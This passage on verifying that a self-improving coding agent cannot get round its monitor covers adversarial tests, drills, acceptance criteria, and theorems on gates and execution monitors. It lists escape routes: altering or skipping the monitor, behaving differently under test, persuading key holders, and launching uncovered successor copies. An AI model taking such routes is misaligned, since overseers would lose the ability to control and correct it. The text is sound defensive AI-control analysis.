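A specification can also leave something out. Suppose the comparator's specification requires it to return "inside" whenever all four values are within their limits, but doesn't say how old the values may be. A comparator proven to meet that specification would accept last month's score. seL4's developers still run hundreds of tests on every code change, partly to confirm that the specification matches what they intended.

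*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor keeps an agent's actions within a contract whatever the agent proposes. The proof needs no assumptions about the agent, which makes it valuable for a self-improving system whose future behaviour nobody can describe in advance. But it holds only if the monitor intercepts every action and interprets it correctly, and the company has to test both conditions on its own machines.

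### The kernel against an agent built to escape

The most direct way to test tamper resistance is to attempt tampering. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel governs a self-improving program that proposes and applies changes to its own components. Because the production system holds confidential data, the developers built an exact replica and attacked it at increasing levels of realism.

| Test | Attempts | Result |
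| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision function alone | 100 authorisation requests | No bypass |
| Clean virtual machine | 102 authorisation requests | No bypass |
| Full application with the compiled kernel | 6,038 authorisation requests | No bypass, including 3,015 refused forgeries |
| Purpose-built adversary changing the running application | 1,000 self-modifications | The kernel refused all 704 attempts on the protected core and allowed 296 benign changes. |
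| Kill switch on | 300 self-modifications | The kernel refused all 300, of which 91 were benign. |

The 6,240 requests in the first three rows included forged approvals, replayed approvals, substituted keys and attempts to exceed the permitted level of autonomy. The 296 allowed changes matter because a kernel that refused everything would also have stopped all 704 attacks.

The evidence is limited because the developers ran the test themselves and assumed that the signing key and the rule settings were safe. Outsiders can rerun many of the kernel's other tests from its published code, but the results against the self-improving program come from the developers' own records.

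Dobrin and Chmiel also counted only the kernel's decisions and did not confirm that the changes it authorised took effect and persisted. A reviewer of the coding agent should ask for hashes of every protected file from before and after the attack, and for proof that the permitted changes took effect.

Tests before release can miss faults that appear in use. Nine differences emerged after the kernel's rewrite went live, including different handling of malformed requests and checks that ran in a different order. Some were faults in the new code, and in others the test's expected answer was out of date.

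### What 704 refusals can show

If the kernel wrongly allows each attack with probability p, and the attacks are independent, the chance that it refuses all 704 is (1 − p)⁷⁰⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest value of p that is reasonably compatible with the result:

p ≈ 3/704 ≈ 0.43%

The 0.43% figure is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true failure rate were higher, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that made another 704 attempts against a kernel with a 0.43% failure rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

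Attacks are rarely independent, however. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study what happens when failures cluster. In the model they use, x is the overall failure rate and λ is the chance that one failure follows another. The chance of n tests without failure is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

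If λ equals x, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. The table applies the formula to 704 clean results.

| Chance that one failure follows another | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Same as the overall rate (independent tests) | 0.43% |
| 50% | 0.84% |
| 90% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 95% |

In the last row, the system either fails every test or passes every test, so 704 tests give no more information than one. The kernel's test may have been closer to this case than to 704 independent tests. The kernel gave the same reason for all 704 refusals, so a single rule may have produced them all.

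The formula also needs a stable failure rate, but the rate depends on which attacks the adversary chooses, and no value of λ can correct for that. Suppose 20 kinds of attack exist and one always works. A test that repeats eight of the others a million times will find no failures, but an agent that discovers the working kind will succeed with it every time.

Deliberately planted faults are even harder to find by trial. *Testing* (2000) describes code that misbehaves only after receiving a phrase such as "attack at dawn". There are about 10²⁰ strings of that length made of lower-case letters and spaces, so random inputs would almost certainly never trigger it. If the agent has contributed any code to the comparator or the libraries it uses, the reviewer needs to know who inspected that code.

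The number of different routes testers tried is more informative than the number of attempts. The inventory of write paths lists nine kinds of things the agent can write, and testers should attack through each. They also need an agent that is trying to escape. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which tested three command-line coding agents, calls a boundary *degraded* if it holds only while the model complies. A cooperative agent could work behind such a boundary for months without exposing the weakness.

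### Finding actions that bypassed the check

Staff can check whether the comparator is always invoked by looking up the verdict that permitted each of the agent's actions. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel has a background program that looks for allowed actions that bypassed the expected checkpoints. For the coding agent, staff can check that each repair published in the repository has a matching pass in the supervisor's log.

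At 50 repairs per 8-hour session, the agent publishes about 4,500 repairs in a 30-day month of continuous work. If 4,497 of them have a matching pass, the other three may have used a route that nobody listed, or the log may be faulty. The reviewer should withhold approval until staff know which. The lists of repairs and passes must come from separate systems, because a supervisor that produced both would leave any repair it missed out of both. Staff can test the matching by publishing a harmless repair without a pass and seeing whether anyone notices.

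Matching finds a bypass only after it has happened, and only if the action left a record. Khan also blocked unapproved routes in advance by allowing tools to make network connections only to SoundGate. If a developer forgot to connect a tool to the gate, the tool's first outside action failed with a visible error. Files, local messages and shared memory needed separate restrictions. A test tool bypassed the gate through all three before Khan applied these restrictions, and through none of them afterwards. Khan treats complete coverage as a condition each deployment must meet, because proofs about the gate cannot establish it.

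### Drills

A drill deliberately breaks one part of the setup to check that the agent halts. Staff should first confirm that the agent starts in the same setup with nothing broken, because otherwise an unrelated fault could cause the halt.

| Drill | Expected response | Failure to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the comparator before start-up. | The supervisor starts no new version and alerts staff. | The agent starts on yesterday's verdict. |
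| Stop the comparator during a session. | The supervisor issues no new passes, and the repository stops accepting repairs when the current pass expires. | Passes renew automatically. |
| Corrupt the envelope record. | The signature check fails, and the supervisor refuses to load the record. | The supervisor uses default limits instead. |
| Restore record 8 when the hardware counter is at 9. | The supervisor refuses the record even though its signatures are valid. | The supervisor checks only the signatures. |
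| Withhold the sealed-test score. | The comparator does not return "inside", and no new version starts. | The comparator treats an empty list of failures as a perfect score. |

The last drill needs several versions. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for authorising high-risk actions by AI agents. Under these rules, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting evidence cannot permit an action, and each has its own label. Staff should therefore also run the drill with an old score, a score for a different adapter, and two scores that disagree. The separate labels help them find the cause of a halt.

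The expected response needs a time limit. If the repository accepts repairs for up to an hour after each check, the agent could publish about six more repairs after the comparator stops. The reviewer has to decide whether to accept that or make the passes expire sooner.

Recovery needs testing too. In Khan's drills, SoundGate's clients did not act when the gate had never started or when Khan killed it during a session. After a restart, the gate released new work but blocked a repeat of an action it had released before the crash. It will not start if it finds damage in the middle of its log, because records of earlier decisions might be missing. The coding agent's supervisor should likewise restart with the current record and the last validated version.

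One layer of protection can hide a fault in another. In one of Dobrin and Chmiel's examples, two checkpoints would each refuse the same change. If the outer checkpoint always acts first, the inner one could stop working without affecting any test result. Staff should therefore use a copy of the system to test each layer with the others switched off, and confirm that it still refuses the change. They should also run the safer drills on the live system, because a copy may have different passwords or settings.

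### Acceptance criteria for the coding agent

The reviewer should require every row of the table below, because the protection can fail if any one part is lost. The periods are a matter of judgement, and a company whose agent could do more harm would want longer ones.

| What to establish | Evidence | Accept only if | Repeat when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The comparator follows its specification. | All 1,024 combinations, values at the limits, and planted faults | One combination gives "inside", and the tests catch every planted fault. | The comparator changes. |
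| The specification matches what the company wants. | Worked cases, including old and conflicting measurements | The key holders agree with every verdict. | The record gains a new kind of entry. |
| The agent cannot alter the protection. | A four-week attack by an outside team that knows the design and has the agent's permissions | The team tries all nine kinds of write path, no protected file changes, and permitted changes still take effect. | The agent gains a tool, a permission or a more capable model. |
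| The comparator always runs. | 30 days of repository records matched against the supervisor's log | Every repair has a pass, and staff detect the planted one. | Every month |
| The arrangement fails closed. | Every drill on a copy, and the safer ones on the live system | Every response is as expected, and repairs stop within an hour. | The supervisor, operating system or settings change, and every three months. |
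| The measurements detect a bad version. | Frozen versions with known faults, mixed with sound ones | The comparator stops every version that staff have placed clearly outside the envelope. | The test items or graders change. |
| Someone has checked each assumption. | A list covering signing keys, hardware, administrators and suppliers | A named person has checked each entry and signed for it. | A person, supplier or machine on the list changes. |

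## Whether a capable enough self-improver could get round any monitor

If an outside team tries for four weeks to break the coding agent's protection and fails, that shows the protection can withstand attackers of roughly that skill. But a self-improver is meant to become more capable, and it might eventually find a route the team missed. Whether any monitor could withstand a capable enough agent depends on where the monitor is located and which kind of route the agent takes. "Monitor" here means the comparator, the parts that supply its inputs, and the parts that enforce its result.

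| Kind of route | Monitor inside the code the agent can write | Monitor outside that code, on the same machine | Monitor on separate systems run by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alter the monitor | An ordinary edit is enough. | The agent needs a flaw in the operating system or processor. | The agent needs a flaw in the network's defences or a stolen credential. |
| Avoid invoking it | An edit drops the call. | The agent needs a way to start a new version without the supervisor. | The agent needs a service that accepts its work without a verdict. |
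| Mislead it | The agent writes the measurements itself. | The agent has to behave well in tests and differently at work. | The extra distance makes no difference. |
| Persuade its keepers | The agent has no need to. | An administrator changes a setting because the agent gave a good reason. | More of the decisions depend on people, so the agent has more chances. |
| Build a successor it does not cover | The agent starts a copy that lacks the monitor. | The copy runs under another account. | The copy runs on a machine that the company doesn't know about. |

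Moving the monitor further away helps most against an agent that alters or avoids it. It does little against an agent that misleads the monitor, and it can make persuasion more useful to the agent. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They also warn that giving a small group too much power makes its members targets, a warning that applies to the company's five key holders.

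### Rules inside the writable code

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove a corollary they call "no internal hard invariants". An invariant is a rule that is supposed to hold permanently, such as "never lower the alarm threshold". The corollary implies that a program that can rewrite its whole source code cannot guarantee that a rule written into that code will always hold.

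The program in their proof consists of a body, H, and a stored description of the body, φ(H), from which it can rebuild its complete source. It uses a simulator f_T, which runs a program for at most T steps, an evaluator V and a modifier M. At each stage, the program e simulates itself, evaluates the result and writes a successor:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

The proof makes three assumptions:

- The program can recover its own source exactly.
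- It can compute where each part of the source begins and ends.
- Each stage produces a complete successor, which runs at the next stage.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang then show that a finite chain of working self-improvers can end in any source code. They choose an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that steps through every possible block of stored data until it reaches one containing the target code. A final step outputs that code. The chain can also replace the part of the program that performs the edits.

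It follows that some chain of edits changes the rule, since the rule is part of the source. An evaluator that rejects such edits cannot guarantee that the rule stays intact, because the evaluator is also part of the source and an earlier edit could weaken it. Unconditional protection therefore needs a boundary that the program cannot write to, such as hardware, an external runtime or an institution.

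The accept-all evaluator is a large assumption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter evaluator limits which successors a system produces. A deterministic program that keeps its own modifier and evaluator has only one chain of successors, and that chain might never change the rule. The corollary therefore describes what could change under the design, not whether a particular agent will remove a particular safeguard.

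The paper also finds no evidence that current language models meet its definition of complete introspection. For example, no one has established that a deployed model can read and control all its own weights. But an agent needs much less than complete introspection to break an internal rule. The coding agent can edit every file in its scaffold, so it can change any rule stored there even without a complete description of itself.

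An unconditional guarantee therefore requires an outside boundary, but the corollary does not show that any boundary is sufficient. It assumes that the program cannot write beyond the boundary, which is what the company has to ensure. If the agent can exploit a flaw in the supervisor to change it, the supervisor is within the agent's reach, wherever it runs.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

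A monitor that the agent cannot alter may still accept or reject the wrong changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate can be both sound and complete for all possible programs (Theorem 1). A gate is a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposal to replace the current agent with a candidate. It is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every real improvement.

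The proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise.

1. Assume that a gate V is both sound and complete.
2. Let p be a program that finishes and outputs 0. It scores 0, so a candidate is an improvement exactly when it scores 1.
3. Write a candidate q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1.
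4. Suppose V accepts q. Then q outputs 0 and scores 0, so V has accepted a candidate that is no improvement. V is not sound.
5. Suppose V rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement. V is not complete.
6. V must either accept or reject, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

Step 3 requires q to use its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists, so the step is not circular.

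The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some program scores higher than another. If the validated envelope concerns behaviour, the score can be whether a program stays inside it on every possible input. No gate can therefore accept all the candidates that always stay inside and reject all the others. This is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general procedure for deciding non-trivial facts about what programs do. The newer proof also constructs, for each gate, a candidate on which that gate fails.

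Several changes to the gate seem as if they might avoid the problem.

| Change to the gate | Result |
| --- | --- |
| It only has to find one improvement among the proposals. | It still fails, because one proposal can be a candidate that is good only if the gate does not choose it, and all the others can be copies of p. |
| It makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time. | An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of choices and take the likelier verdict. Theorem 1 already rules that program out. |
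| It hides its code from the agent. | The agent cannot build the bad candidate directly, but the candidate still exists, and each verdict helps the agent predict the gate. |
| It remembers earlier proposals. | For every state of its memory, some candidate makes it fail. |
| It asks a person. | The theorem does not apply, because it covers only fully automatic gates. |

The last row leaves open whether people would do better than an automatic gate. A person who relies on the agent's summary could make the same mistakes.

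### Safety at the cost of improvements

A gate that rejects every candidate is sound, because it never accepts a bad one. The theorem therefore rules out only the combination of perfect safety and perfect progress. A sound gate rejects the candidate q, so the company loses an improvement, but the agent does not escape. Theorem 1 therefore cannot support the claim that a capable enough agent will get past any monitor.

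A less drastic option is to accept a candidate only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a program can check, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. Such a gate is sound if its proof system is sound, but it still misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list everything the gate accepts by going through all possible proofs in order, but no program can list every real improvement.

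Making the company's comparator stricter would not be enough to make it sound. A sound comparator needs a mathematical definition of what counts as acceptable, and nobody has one for the alignment of a coding agent. The company uses a sealed test instead, which a version below the limit can sometimes pass by luck. Even if the company raised the alarm threshold to 400 passes out of 400, an agent that recognised the test might still pass.

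### What time limits restore

A gate can be both sound and complete if the score is something it can finish measuring. *The Self-Improvement Problem* replaces the original score with a time-limited one, under which a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate considers at most B proposals and allows T_E steps to generate each one. It then needs to simulate at most

T + B × (T_E + T)

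steps. If T and T_E are each a million and B is 100, that comes to 201 million steps. By trying every proposal within these limits, the gate always finds an improvement in the time-limited score if one is there, and never accepts anything else.

The candidate from Theorem 1 now fails because it would have to run the gate inside itself, and the gate takes more than T steps. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

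The guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while true performance falls. For example, an agent might start by doing all ten of its tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update might then make one slow task fast enough but break another.

| Version | Correct in time (what the gate sees) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
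| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and each acceptance is correct by the gate's own measure. None of the versions deceives the gate or even takes account of it. A fixed baseline would not help, because the measured score never falls.

For the coding agent, the equivalent might be a series of adapters whose repairs pass their tests more often but also fail more often after a month of use. Neither the sealed test nor an 8-hour session lasts long enough to reveal this. The paper recommends repeating the evaluation periodically with a larger limit, so the company could, for example, recheck a sample of last month's repairs. It is an open question how far performance can drift between these longer checks if the agent adapts to their schedule.

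### What a monitor can enforce by watching

The gates above check a candidate before deployment. An *execution monitor* watches a program as it runs and stops it before it breaks a policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that the policies such monitors can enforce are all *safety properties*, a technical term much narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech.

Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions in a run must be enough to decide whether the run complied, and a compliant run must not have broken the policy at any earlier point. A violation therefore happens at a definite moment, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

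| Policy for the coding agent | Enforceable by an execution monitor? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It never writes to the envelope record. | Yes | The monitor can stop it before the write. |
| It never publishes a repair without a valid pass. | Yes | The monitor can stop it before it publishes. |
| It eventually reports every failed repair. | No | However long the monitor waits, the agent might still send the report later. |
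| It behaves the same way in tests and at work. | No | The monitor would have to compare different runs. |
| It refuses at least 94% of harmful requests. | No | The rate depends on many runs, including future ones. |

With a deadline, a monitor could detect a missing report, but stopping the agent at that point would not produce the report. Basin and his co-authors refine the theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Monitors that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class. For example, a supervisor could send the missing report itself.

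The sealed test deals with the last two policies differently, by running the agent many times and comparing the results. It can estimate how often the agent misbehaves, but it cannot stop a particular act while the agent is doing real work.

Schneider's result does not depend on how capable the monitored program is. If every route to the repository goes through the supervisor, even a far more capable agent cannot publish without a pass. However, *Science of Security Historical Perspective* says the theorem requires the monitor to get control at every event that matters to the policy and to be protected from subversion. A more capable agent would be better at finding places where these conditions fail. It could also do harm that the policy permits, such as publishing a subtly flawed repair that has a valid pass.

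### Whether isolation can hold as capability grows

Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation to hold indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way round most defences, but they do not prove this.

A simple calculation shows why the expectation is reasonable. Suppose the protection contains N undiscovered flaws, and each month the agent has a chance c of finding any particular one. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that it finds at least one is

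1 − (1 − c)ᴺ

| Undiscovered flaws | c = 1% | c = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A smaller trusted computing base probably has fewer flaws, so an agent would take longer to get around the monitor. But as the agent becomes more capable, its chance of success approaches 100% unless the base has no flaws at all. The disagreement about isolation is largely about whether anyone can build a flawless base and know that they have.

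Tegmark and Omohundro believe that mathematical proof can stop even a highly capable system from getting round its checks. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They propose software that carries a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that will not run software without one. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. They cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, written in only 300 lines of Python. The AI may write the software and its proof but not the checker.

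They also argue that only proof can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

This argument has a weakness. If the axioms describe the machine incompletely, the violation may occur only in some other machine that fits the description, not the real one. If they describe a finite machine completely, every true safety property has a proof, but the proof may be far too long to find. A machine with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states. So when nobody has found a proof, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe for reasons nobody can demonstrate.

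Critics of provable containment raise the more basic objection that an agent acts in the real world, while a proof covers only a model of it. seL4's proofs, for instance, assume that the processor behaves as modeled, but researchers have extracted secrets from processors designed to protect them. A proof that the agent cannot write to the comparator's memory would not cover a physical effect that the model leaves out.

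Tegmark and Omohundro treat this gap as work still to do. Their list of open problems includes bounding the error from modelling a physical device as a computation, proving that hardware would detect every physically possible attack, and building sensors whose readings are provably valid. They accept that an adversary with enough energy could probably destroy any device. Hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering stops the adversary from getting the keys, but it also lets the adversary cause an outage.

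Until someone solves these problems, the claim that proof can bind any intelligence depends on the model being right. If the model is right, the claim holds, because all 1,024 combinations of the comparator's inputs have a known result, and no amount of intelligence can change that result while the code and hardware work as specified. Proofs can therefore remove whole classes of flaw, even if nobody can show that N is zero for the whole arrangement.

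The proposal also would not cover the coding agent itself. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. The two propose using AI to discover useful methods and then rewriting those methods as ordinary, verified code. A company that runs a language model today could apply their approach to the supervisor, the comparator and perhaps the hardware, but it would have no proof of how the model behaves.

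Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that designers should not build a system that searches for ways round its safeguards and then count on the safeguards to stop it. People cannot list every strategy available to something more intelligent than they are, so if a system is looking for a way out, the design has already failed. He would still include safeguards as a backup in case the design is wrong.

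This advice is hard to apply because a company may not know which kind of system it has. Selecting versions by score can favour those that have lost their check, even if no version ever looks for a way round it. Designs that remove the motive to interfere would help, but their strongest guarantees do not apply to a comparator that can halt the agent. The company therefore needs the boundary even if it accepts Yudkowsky's argument.

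Yudkowsky's argument affects how staff should respond to refused attempts. Suppose the supervisor blocks 30 edits to protected files during a week of ordinary work. On his view, staff should stop the agent and find out why it keeps attempting them, because the next attempt may use a route that nobody has blocked. They should not take the refusals as evidence that the boundary works and let the agent continue.

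### When the AI writes the code around the boundary

An agent's current write permissions don't show what it has already influenced. If the agent wrote part of the supervisor last year, a flaw in that part may remain after the company has withdrawn the agent's access. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. This prevents later edits but preserves any flaw already in the scripts.

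Reading the source code may not reveal such a flaw. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the instructions that a machine runs. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compromised compiler can insert a hidden flaw into the programs it translates, including new versions of itself. This can happen even when the source code of the compiler and of those programs is clean.

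Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He pointed out that he could have targeted any program that handles other programs, or even the code built into a processor, and that flaws are harder to detect at lower levels. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, he later confirmed carrying out the attack inside his own organisation. A colleague discovered it only because a mistake in the hidden code made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

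The computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a partial defence, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, and then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source and the process is repeatable, the final output should be identical to it. This works only if the second compiler does not contain the same hidden flaw. It also checks only that the compiler matches its source, so someone still has to check the source.

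A similar problem arises if the model the company is checking also writes the code that checks it. Suppose the model behind the coding agent wrote 4,000 of the supervisor's 5,000 lines. That alone would not mean that any line was faulty.

A flaw in those lines need not be deliberate. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of error, it may leave such an error in the supervisor and then, as the coding agent, make changes that the supervisor misses for the same reason. A reviewer based on the same model could overlook the error too. A reviewer based on another developer's model would help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

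The subtitle of Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* suggests that "it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software". This helps little if the model wrote the supervisor, the software that is supposed to check it. The company would then trust the supervisor because it trusts the model, and trust the model because the supervisor reports that it is "inside" its validated envelope.

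Tegmark and Omohundro's rule about the checker offers a way out of the circle. AI can write large programs if something small and independent can verify each result, so people should write the verifying part themselves. For the coding agent, this would cover:

- the comparator
- the program that checks signatures on the record
- the tests that run all 1,024 combinations
- the written specification that says what each part must do.

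The supervisor and the test runner are too large for this, so the company would have to rely on review, planted faults and attacks by outsiders. It should also record who or what wrote each file in the trusted computing base. If staff later find that a model tends to make a particular kind of mistake, they can check every file that model wrote for it.
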